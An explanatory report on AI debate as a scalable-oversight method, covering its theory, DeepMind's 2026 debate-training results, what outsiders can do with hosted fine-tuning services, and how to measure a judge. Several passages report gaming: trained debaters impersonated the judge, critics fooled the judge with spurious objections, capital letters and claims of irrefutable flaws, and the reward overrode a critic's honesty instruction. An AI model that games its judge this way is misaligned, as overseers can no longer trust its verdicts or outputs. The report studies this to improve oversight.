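# AI Debate Experiments That Outside Researchers Can Run Through Hosted Model Services

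## How AI debate works and why training matters to it

AI debate is a method for supervising an AI system whose work its supervisors cannot check unaided. Two models argue for and against an answer, and a judge, either a person or a third model, reads the exchange and decides who won. The judge is usually less capable than either debater. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models. Most later experiments have skipped the training and had existing models argue. This is far cheaper but answers a somewhat different question, and the difference matters to anyone studying debate outside a large laboratory.

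People can teach a model some tasks by demonstrating the right behaviour for it to imitate. For other tasks, nobody can give a demonstration, but anyone can recognise success. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. Tasks are harder still when the answers can contain flaws that a person would miss even while looking straight at them, such as a subtle gap in a long proof. A second model could point the flaw out, but the person would then have to tell a real flaw from an invented one, and may need help with that too, and so on. Debate continues this series of challenges until it reaches a claim that the judge can settle.

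### The 2018 proposal

Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer (the two answers may agree). They then take turns making short statements. The judge reads everything and picks a winner. Scoring is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

In one example, two debaters argue about where a person should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the single line of argument the debaters chose to pursue, not a full list of each place's merits. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, compared this process to expert witnesses arguing before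 a jury.

A mathematical example shows how much such a game might help a weak judge. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, and the judge can test whether a single number is prime but cannot count them all. Alice gives a total for the whole range and a total for its lower half, which together imply a total for the upper half. If the total for the whole range is false, at least one of the half totals must be false too, and Bob identifies a false one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers, about n splits reduce the dispute to a single number, which the judge tests. Irving and colleagues generalise this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time who checks answers directly can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge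 can handle PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and any amount of time, which computer scientists believe is much larger.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out that the original framework demanded a lot of the honest debater, assuming it could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which an honest debater can win using a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many.

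Whether any of this carries over to real models and judges depends on the 2018 paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as an empirical question. If the claim holds, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and the remaining task is to get models to debate well. The paper proposes doing this through self-play, in which copies of one model take both sides and both learn from the result, as in the programs that mastered Go. As a debater gets better at finding flaws, its opponent has to give answers with fewer flaws.

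Irving and colleagues also raised several concerns. Judges may believe whatever they already wanted to believe. Training a model to be as convincing as possible seems uncomfortably close to training it to deceive. Learning might also go in cycles. If both debaters become honest, they could forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and lying could then start to win debates again. Watching two fixed models argue would not reveal such a cycle.

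The paper's one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge's accuracy was 59.4% on random pixels and 88.9% on pixels chosen in a debate. Although the paper proposed training debaters, the debaters in this experiment were an untrained search procedure that tried thousands of continuations before each move.

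### One debate, from answer to reward

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on competition mathematics at Google DeepMind. One debater, the proposer, solves the problem, and the other, the critic, assesses or attacks the solution (the paper calls them Alice and Bob). One of the debates printed in the paper is about finding the smallest possible value of E × F, where x, y and z are positive numbers, E = x/y + y/z + z/x, F = y/x + z/y + x/z, and E + F = 8.

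The proposer noted that F = 8 − E, so the product equals E(8 − E), which is largest at E = 4 and shrinks as E moves away from 4. The task is therefore to find how far E can get from 4. The three fractions that add up to E are the roots of a cubic equation and must all be positive real numbers. The proposer worked out that this requires E to be at least (√105 − 3)/2, about 3.62. It treated that bound as the actual minimum of E and answered (11√105 − 81)/2, about 15.86.

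The critic, limited to 100 words, objected that the cubic has only one real root when E equals the bound exactly. It concluded that no x, y and z produce that value, so the answer based on it must be wrong.

The judge, a smaller model, checked the objection. At the bound, three real roots would have to be equal, and since they multiply to 1, each would equal 1 and E would equal 3, which it does not. The judge also tried and failed to find the true minimum, which is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97, so the proposer was off by less than one percent. Even without the right answer, the judge could see that the proposer's answer depended on an impossible value, so it ruled for the critic.

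Kenton and colleagues then turn the verdict into rewards by sampling the judge eight times on each debate. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour and the critic's is the remainder, so six votes out of eight for the proposer would give 0.75 and 0.25. If all eight votes had matched the verdict printed here, the proposer would have received 0 and the critic 1. The debaters' rewards don't depend on the ground truth, meaning the known correct answer. The researchers used it only to measure training progress, because the method is meant for tasks where no known answer is available.

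The critic's reward also doesn't depend on whether its objection is sound. In another printed debate, the proposer had solved its problem correctly, but the critic alleged a contradiction in how it handled a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection. If the objection had fooled the judge, the critic would have received the same reward as it did for catching the real error.

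A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn a text into probabilities for what comes next. Sampling from a model means drawing text from those probabilities. This leaves the weights unchanged, so one debate has no effect on the next. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, in the simplest case by having the model imitate example texts. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but the model produces its own attempts, each attempt receives a score, called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In the debate above, a reward of 0 would push the proposer slightly away from solutions like the one it gave, and a reward of 1 would push the critic towards objections like the one it made. Training repeats this over many debates.

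### Helping a judge and training a model

Two different activities go by the name of debate. In one, somebody has an answer in hand and wants to know whether to accept it. The models argue, the judge decides, and nobody's weights change. Researchers call this debate at inference time, inference being the term for running a model as it stands. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied it on coding and logic problems, asking whether a critic helps a weak judge to label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong. (A separate line of work uses "debate" for a group discussion among models that ends in a vote. It has no judge and is a different method.)

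In the other activity, training, the verdicts serve as rewards, and the debate is not needed afterwards. Irving and colleagues already noted that once training is over, one can stop as soon as the debaters have stated their answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that shares its title with the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the proposer's first response at deployment. They liken the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case whatever the facts. They consider the protocol to be working correctly even if the critic lies, provided the proposer's first answers are right.

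This departs from the original 2018 paper, which listed among its reasons for optimism that nobody in the game has to lie and that no player is rewarded for fooling the judge. A critic that gains whenever the judge rejects a solution is rewarded for fooling the judge into rejecting correct ones. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this in order to subject every answer to the strongest attack available, though they concede that the critic's tricks in their own runs (capital letters, claims of irrefutable flaws) do not inspire confidence.

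Using debate to judge a single answer and using it to train a model need different measures of success. For judging, the natural measure is judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the truth. For training, it is proposer accuracy, the share of the proposer's own answers that are right, because those answers are what remains after training. One measure can rise while the other falls. Suppose that, on a hundred questions, the proposer starts out right 50 times and the judge's verdict is correct 90 times. After training, the proposer is right 75 times but the verdict is correct only 80 times. Training has made the proposer much better but the debate less reliable for checking answers. Something like this happened in a concurrent experiment by Wells and others. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the proposer's accuracy rose while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious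 objections.

A judge's success in debates between existing models is not direct evidence about debate as a training method. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made this point about their own very large study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which used about five million model calls. They also wrote that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only for debaters that have converged in training. They thought it sensible to check the untrained case first, which seems right as a check on the starting point.

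Training moves models away from that starting point and towards whatever the judge rewards. In the 2026 DeepMind runs, one version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and to object only to material errors. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by late training, because the reward had overridden the instruction. Anyone who sampled debates from the untrained model would have seen a fairly honest critic and learned little about the one that training produced. Proposers that trained without a critic learned to write passages that impersonated the judge or a critic, and the rate of impersonation was about 90% by 30% of the way through training. This is judge hacking, which means winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

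Training may also change how useful a protocol's features are. Elasky and colleagues found no measurable change in the judge's performance when they removed the rebuttal rounds from their debates, but they did not study the value of rebuttals for training. In the DeepMind training runs, a rebuttal from the proposer helped when the researchers had deliberately weakened the judge, but in preliminary runs it did not help with the standard judge. The two findings do not contradict each other because the tasks and models differ, but the first would have been a poor reason to drop rebuttals from a training experiment.

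Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, takes a middle position by imitating training. It samples many outputs and favours those the judge scores highest, and it claims that success under this kind of selection is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning to work. The "not sufficient" part is hard to dispute, but "necessary" is more of a conjecture, because selection can only pick from what a model already produces, while training can build up behaviour that was very rare at the start.

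### Stances, baselines and hidden information

Debate experiments differ in who decides what a debater argues for. Researchers can assign each debater an answer to defend, whether or not the model would have given it, or let the debater choose its own stance. Elasky and colleagues use chosen stances, so the proposer writes its own solution and the critic may agree or disagree with it. Assigned stances make comparisons simpler because every question has one debater defending the right answer and another defending a wrong one. They are less well suited to studying training, because a proposer that is given its answer has no accuracy to improve.

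The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that this is the everyday situation of a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. In many studies, however, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who trusted every consultant would score 50%. The 2024 DeepMind study acknowledged that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. Open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its answer, is a fairer test of what a critic adds. In another comparison, the judge answers alone.

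Researchers also have to make the judge weaker than the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did this by letting the debaters, but not the judge, read a science-fiction story. The judge saw a question about the story, two possible answers, and the debaters' arguments, including quotations that a tool had checked against the text. This information asymmetry is an imperfect substitute for a gap in ability, because a debate can then help merely by passing on facts that the judge was missing. In the mathematics debate above, the judge could see the whole problem and every line of the solution but lacked skill.

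Few people can repeat the DeepMind experiment. Anyone can pay to query the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but the debaters came from a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class whose weights Google does not release, and they were trained with a proprietary algorithm on a proprietary problem set. Outsiders can pay for services that run models and, in some cases, let them change a model's weights. How much can they learn about trained debate with only that access?

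## What hosted services let an outsider do in late 2026

How much an outsider can learn depends first on what a service exposes. Customers' programs send requests to a vendor's models through an application programming interface, or API. The API returns at least text, and for some models it also returns the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word). With managed fine-tuning, the customer uploads data or a scoring program and receives a tuned model, but does not see the training loop. On a programmable training service, the customer writes the loop and the vendor supplies the hardware. None of these services gives outsiders as much access as Kenton and colleagues had at Google DeepMind.

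### Text and token probabilities

With only text access, a researcher can run debates between existing models and vary the prompts, the number of rounds or the judge. They can also run best-of-N experiments, in which they sample N arguments and keep the one the judge scores highest.

A researcher can estimate a judge's confidence from text alone by asking for the verdict repeatedly, as the DeepMind team did with its eight votes per debate. Eight votes give only a rough estimate. If a judge would side with the proposer 80% of the time, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 8), or about 14 percentage points, and reducing it to 4 points takes 100 votes. With token probabilities, one call is enough, because the judge answers "A" or "B" and the API reports the probability of that letter. If the judge reasons before it answers, though, this probability measures something different from the share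 of votes. It depends on the reasoning that came before the letter, and the reasoning in another run might have led to the other letter.

OpenAI's support for token probabilities has been patchy. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* (2026), one user got the probability of the chosen token from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4, but requests for two or more alternatives at each position caused server errors on every model except GPT-5.1. The missing alternatives matter little for a two-way verdict, because nearly all the remaining probability belongs to the other letter. However, one of the API's standard error messages rules out token probabilities for reasoning models, and some of the thread's successful requests explicitly switched reasoning off. According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, customers can switch reasoning off on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna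 but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol are therefore doubtful choices for a study of judge confidence, and a test call would be sensible before building a study around any of the four.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a safer choice because whoever runs one can read the probabilities directly. Some training services also return them to customers.

### OpenAI's fine-tuning shutdown

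Managed fine-tuning takes several kinds of input. A researcher could upload examples to train a judge to label debates correctly, or to train a debater to imitate winning arguments. A debater could also learn from preference pairs that mark which of two arguments a judge found stronger. Some services also accept a grader, which is a program or model that scores each new output during training.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July, it also shut out organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start a new job. The choice of models was already narrow. A user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* (2026) counted only GPT-4.1 variants for supervised fine-tuning and o4-mini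 for reinforcement learning.

Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires the base model they came from. It plans to retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027, so a GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on the last day possible would run for about a week.

This makes exact replication impossible for any debate study that tuned these models. The tuned debater exists only on OpenAI's servers. After the shutdown, other researchers can neither query it nor rebuild it from the original training data. They will have only what its makers saved, such as transcripts and verdicts. They can repeat the procedure on another model, but if the result differs, they won't know whether the original finding was fragile or the new model behaves differently. Studies that used GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 without tuning face much the same problem. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange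 dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but this requires contacting its sales team and is unlikely to suit a small research group.

### Managed tuning at Google and Together

Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record that supervised fine-tuning became generally available on 19 October for Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and on 20 November for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

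Google also offers preference tuning, and its *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* includes sample code for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one, and can have up to 131,072 tokens, ample for a debate transcript. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* strongly recommends supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses before preference tuning on the pairs. A debate study that follows this advice needs a model with only the supervised fine-tuning as a third comparison. Otherwise researchers can't tell whether the judge's preferences helped or whether imitating good arguments was enough.

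Google's reinforcement learning service is its most promising one for debate. According to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, customers supply their own reward function, and the service works only with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the sample job in Google Cloud's *Quickstart*, the model writes 16 responses per prompt, and the service sends them for scoring to a web address the customer controls. A job can take hours or days.

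The customer can write any program to run at that address, so it could run a debate. It would receive a proposer's solution, call a critic and a judge, and return the proposer's share of the votes, as in the DeepMind runs. To train a critic instead, the researcher would put a finished solution in each prompt and reward votes against it. Google allows a new reinforcement learning job to start from the result of an earlier one, so a researcher could alternate between training the proposer and training the critic.

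This would still differ from the DeepMind experiment. The opponent would stay fixed during each job, and the documented loop scores single responses, so training a debater across several turns is awkward. Google also controls the training loop, so the customer can choose settings such as the learning rate and the number of responses but cannot change the update rule. Even so, an outsider can train one side of a debate at a time on a fairly recent closed model.

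Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, also offers managed jobs for supervised fine-tuning and a preference method called DPO. *Together Post-Training* distinguishes these jobs from a newer service on which customers write their own training loop. Google offers tuning for some open-weight models, such as Llama 3.1 (Google Cloud, *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*).

### Writing the training loop on Tinker

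Tinker is a programmable training service from Thinking Machines Lab. It launched in October 2025 and has been open to everyone without a waiting list since the company's *Tinker* announcement that December. The customer's code runs on an ordinary computer and calls Tinker when it needs a large model. The company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) lists four main calls, which fit a debate as follows.

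The researcher's program uses `sample` to draw a solution from the proposer and then an objection from the critic. It sends the exchange to a judge, which can be any model the researcher has access to, and turns the votes into rewards. `forward_backward` then takes the debaters' text and rewards and computes how a small change in each trainable weight would affect the loss, the number that training is meant to lower. The weights change only when the program calls `optim_step`. Finally, `save_state` stores the training state so that the researcher can resume later.

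The loss determines what counts as an improvement. Thinking Machines Lab documents ready-made losses for imitation (cross-entropy) and for reinforcement learning (including importance sampling and PPO). Customers can also write their own, for example to penalise a debater for drifting too far from the original model or to update the critic more slowly than the proposer.

Tinker also comes with example programs. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Cookbook Recipes*, the closest to debate is a multi-agent recipe that trains a model to play against another model or itself. Another recipe uses a language model as the grader, which a debate researcher could replace with a judge that reads both sides. A forecasting recipe rewards accurate probabilities with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. With some changes, this recipe might train a judge to report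 its confidence honestly.

A researcher who controls the training loop can also test for learning in cycles, a concern raised in the 2018 paper. They can save checkpoints, run the final critic against proposers from earlier in training, and see whether it still catches their errors.

In November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* listed open-weight models with from 4 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters (weights). The table gives a selection, with prices in dollars per million tokens. Many of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

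| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Reading a prompt | Generating text | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 9 billion | 0.30 | 0.81 | 1.46 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 0.45 | 1.34 | 1.18 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 1.65 | 7.50 | 6.60 |
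| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 6.00 | 25.00 | 32.00 |

At these prices, a run of 100 updates with 500 debates each would cost about $970 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and $22,300 with Kimi-K3.1-Pro, not including the judge. This assumes that in each debate, the proposer reads a 500-token problem and writes 4,000 tokens, and the critic reads both and writes 500 more. Across 50,000 debates, that is 250 million tokens of reading and 225 million of writing. The estimate also includes 475 million tokens of training, which assumes that both sides learn and that Tinker charges for training on prompts as well as responses. If the judge were Qwen3-8B, a small model on the same price list, and it voted eight times per debate and wrote 500 tokens each time, it would add $510, or less with the discount for rereading the same text. A serious study would need several such runs to compare debate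 with other training methods and repeat each method with different random seeds.

Tinker retires models too. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Deprecations* lists about 20 that were retired on 12 June 2026, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and advises customers not to depend on any specific model. It recommended replacing Qwen3-32B with Qwen3.6-27B, which the company then scheduled for retirement on 23 October. These retirements do less damage than OpenAI's because the original weights remain public. Someone who wants to repeat an experiment can run the same model elsewhere, though this takes more engineering.

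Together AI offers a programmable training service that is compatible with Tinker's interface and lets customers download the trained weights. Tinker charges by the token, but Together charges for each minute the hardware is ready, so customers training debaters pay for idle hardware while their program waits for a slow judge. Together's option to generate new debates while training on earlier ones should reduce this waste. Fireworks AI runs a similar service that returns the probability of every token to the customer's own loss function. Researchers with access to a cluster of machines can also host the whole system themselves using the software described in Google's *Introducing OpenRL* (2026), though the software is still a research preview.

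### Training a small part of the model

Tinker and Google's reinforcement learning service both use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. This method leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, large grids of numbers that each turn one list of numbers into another. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* gives the formula for an n × n matrix W as

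W′ = W + BA

where B has n rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. Training changes only A and B. The number r is the rank, and Tinker's default is 32. If n is 4,096, W contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers, while A and B together contain 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144, which is one sixty-fourth as many. The restriction is that A squeezes 4,096 numbers into 32 before B expands them again, so training can adjust the matrix in at most 32 independent directions.

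Thinking Machines Lab finds that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at small ranks, but falls behind in supervised fine-tuning on large datasets. This is because reinforcement learning gives a model little information to store. When eight votes decide a debate, the reward has nine possible values and so carries at most 3.2 bits. The rewards from 50,000 debates total at most about 160,000 bits, while LoRA adds 262,144 adjustable numbers to just one matrix.

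The company sells LoRA training, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But it has published the research, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives instructions for reproducing the results and reports that LoRA used only about 67% of the compute. The conclusion probably also holds for debate, although a debater whose opponent keeps changing may have more to learn than a model trained against a fixed answer key.

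LoRA can also produce false negatives. It typically needs a learning rate (the size of each update) 20 to 100 times larger than full fine-tuning does. A researcher who copied the full fine-tuning rate from a laboratory's paper might see no improvement and wrongly conclude that debate doesn't work.

Full fine-tuning isn't exclusive to laboratories, since Together offers it for some open-weight models. What outsiders lack is access to the closed models' weights.

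### Restrictions on using model outputs

Contracts also limit what outsiders can do. OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to use outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products, "except for a Permitted Exception". Older wording in OpenAI's *Business terms* allowed two exceptions: building models that mainly classify or organise data, provided customers did not distribute them, and fine-tuning OpenAI's own models.

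Training an open-weight debater on transcripts written by GPT-6 uses OpenAI's outputs, and so does training it on rewards from a GPT-6 judge, because the judge's verdicts are also outputs. It is unclear whether a small research model would count as a competitor. Under the older wording, training a judge on GPT-labelled debates looks acceptable only if the judge is not released publicly. Using an open-weight judge avoids OpenAI's clause, though the judge's own licence still applies.

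### Access levels and possible experiments

| Access | Models available in December 2026 | Debate experiments possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text sampling | Most hosted models, including GPT-6 and Gemini 4 | Debates between unmodified models, changes to prompts and protocols, best-of-N selection |
| Token probabilities | Some GPT-5 models, according to users' tests; open-weight models | Measuring a judge's confidence from a single call |
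| Managed tuning on examples or preference pairs | Several Gemini Flash models; open-weight models at Together and Google; a few OpenAI models, for recent customers only, until 6 January 2027 | Training a judge on labelled debates, or a debater on arguments that won |
| Managed reinforcement learning with a grader | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Training one debater at a time against a fixed opponent |
| Programmable training | Open-weight models on Tinker, Together and Fireworks, with up to 2.8 trillion parameters on Tinker | Training both debaters together, self-play, debates over several turns, custom rewards and losses |
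| Full-parameter training inside a laboratory | The laboratory's own closed and unreleased models | The same training experiments on the strongest models |

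## How accurate and well calibrated the judge is

The judge's verdict is the result when a debate checks an answer and the reward when debates train a model. To interpret either, a researcher needs to know how often the judge errs and in which direction. The direction matters in training because, as Elasky and colleagues point out, accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. Measuring a judge takes only text access and a set of answers the researcher knows to be right or wrong, so it is one of the cheapest experiments an outsider can run.

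### Scoring the verdicts

Accuracy can make a judge that accepts every answer look better than it is. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts all 100 is 70% accurate. A judge that accepts 50 of the 70 right answers and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones is also 70% accurate, but it has some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Macro-F1 separates the two judges. Let TP be the number of right answers the judge accepts, FN the right answers it rejects, TN the wrong answers it rejects and FP the wrong answers it accepts. The F1 score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) for right answers and 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) for wrong ones, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two. The judge that accepts everything gets 140/170, or 0.82, on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is about 0.41. The more discerning judge gets 0.77 and 0.57, so its macro-F1 is 0.67. Elasky and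 colleagues chose macro-F1 because their judges tended to agree with a proposer that nobody opposed.

Macro-F1 also has a weakness, which a reader pointed out in a comment on the LessWrong post *When does debate help a weak judge*. The score of a judge that guesses at random depends on how often it accepts answers. If half the answers are right, a judge that accepts a random 50% of them has a macro-F1 of 0.50, and one that accepts a random 90% has 0.40. A protocol could therefore appear to improve a judge by making it reject more answers. This probably doesn't explain the gains Elasky and colleagues found. Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected about as many right ones as before, whereas a judge that had only become more likely to reject answers in general would have rejected more of both.

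The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, avoids the problem:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

MCC runs from −1 to 1, and random guessing scores about 0 at any acceptance rate. The judge that accepts everything gets 0 by convention (the formula gives 0/0), and the more discerning judge gets 0.36. Kenton and colleagues used MCC in their training runs and treated a fall in it as their working definition of reward hacking. It suits that purpose because it falls if the judge starts accepting too much or rejecting too much.

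### Scoring the confidence

A judge is well calibrated if the answers it calls 70% likely to be right turn out right about 70% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the judge's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If a judge says 90% for a set of answers of which 70% are right, its Brier score is

0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

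If the judge had given 70%, its score would have been 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. A judge that always gave 50% would also score 0.25, so overconfidence here cancels the whole benefit of favoring the correct answer.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. The researcher sorts the judge's probabilities into bins, finds the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share of answers that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. If two judges are each right 70% of the time, one that always gives a probability of 90% has an ECE of 0.20, and one that always gives 70% has an ECE of 0. But giving every answer the same probability doesn't help anyone choose between answers, so researchers should report a measure of discrimination alongside ECE. A common one is AUROC, the chance that the judge assigns more confidence to a randomly chosen correct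 verdict than to a randomly chosen incorrect one, with 0.5 as chance level.

### Getting a probability from a judge

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the usual formula for token probabilities, which divides the total probability of all tokens that spell "yes" in some form by the combined total for "yes" and "no". Fewer vendors now support this method. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic has never returned token probabilities for its Claude models and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro.

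Token probabilities can also be nearly useless when they are available. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) explains that when a judge reasons before it answers, the verdict token only repeats a decision already made. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that token probabilities rose above 0.999 when judges gave their verdicts in a structured format. For three Qwen3.5 judges, the AUROC was between 0.32 and 0.49, so these judges were, if anything, more confident when they were wrong.

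Asking for an immediate verdict avoids the copying problem but can make the judge worse. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested small open models as judges with a limit of either 10 or 8,192 tokens. On one commonsense benchmark, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 71% with the short limit and 95% with the long one. On mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges tested with both limits did better with the short one, but every judge was given the reference answer. A debate judge has to check the mathematics itself, so I don't expect that result to hold for debate.

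A researcher can instead ask the judge to state a probability. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) compared stated probabilities with token probabilities on 490 pairs of responses and found average calibration errors of 0.12 and 0.27, respectively. In the highest of five bins, the token probabilities for response A averaged 98%, but A was the better response only 61% of the time. In the highest bin for stated probabilities, the stated probability was 88% and A was better 76% of the time. The average errors give all five bins equal weight. Weighting the bins by size would probably have raised the average for token probabilities, because most of them fell near 0 or 1, where their errors were larger than 0.27.

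Hsiao found that telling the judge it had been "consistently overconfident" in the past cut calibration error by about four percentage points across ten models that checked texts for factual errors. Asking the judge to argue both sides before deciding barely improved calibration. Using both instructions together lowered the balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on each class) of older models by 1.8 points and raised that of newer ones by 0.7. Hsiao did not test mathematics or coding, the usual subjects of debate experiments, so the size of the benefit there is uncertain.

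The remaining method is to count repeated votes. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) reports that calibration was best at about 10 runs for most models, with little gain from more. Extra votes show more reliably which answer the judge favors, but they can't correct a judge that favors the wrong one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that, on an adversarial benchmark, the correlation between errors in repeated votes from one model was at least 0.94 for Qwen3 judges and about 0.7 for MiniMax judges. With the smallest Qwen3 model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

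These methods can disagree about the same judge, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to state which one they used. For a debate judge that reasons before it answers, the best default looks like asking it to state a probability, then repeating the vote to check how stable that probability is.

### Choosing between answers to the same question

A judge can agree fairly well with the truth overall and still be poor at picking the best of several outputs. In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5 used a scale from 0 to 100 to score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many researchers would accept. But picking the response with the highest score gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that always picking the best response would have given. The judge found the best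 response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

Much of the agreement between the judge and the reference came from differences between prompts. On some prompts, every model gave weak responses, and both the judge and the reference scored them all low. That raises the overall correlation but doesn't help anyone choose among four responses to one prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

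Recalibration can't fix this, because replacing every 90 with a 70 and every 80 with a 60 doesn't change the order of the scores or which response the judge picks. When there were only two responses, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. In small tests with four responses, though, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately. Using a stronger judge was more reliable. GPT-5.2 achieved 69% of the possible improvement on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

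This matters for debate because best-of-N experiments choose among arguments about the same question. Many reinforcement learning algorithms also compare several attempts at the same problem, although Landesberg did not test training. Before using a judge for either purpose, a researcher should measure how well it ranks outputs for the same question.

### Order, length and overconfidence

Judges respond to things unrelated to correctness. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of two responses, the verdict changed in 32% of cases for Qwen3-1.7B and in 12–15% for the MiniMax models. They also measured verbosity bias by adding harmless filler to a response, and it was 55% for Qwen3-1.7B and about 13% for MiniMax. More accurate judges were less biased, but even a 12% flip rate could hide the few points of accuracy that often separate two debate protocols.

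Debate gives a model an incentive to exploit such biases. In preliminary DeepMind runs without a word limit, the critic's objections grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues controlled this with limits of up to 150 words, which left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

Judges also tend to overstate their confidence. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs in which one response is correct and the other subtly wrong. GPT-4o was right about half the time and was poorly calibrated by all three measures of confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 39 points with stated confidence, 45 with token probabilities and 47 with ten votes. Qwen3-235B, which was right 77% of the time, had an ECE of 12 points with stated confidence. These models are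 old by late 2026, but debate experiments use weak judges on purpose, so GPT-4o's figures may be the more relevant ones.

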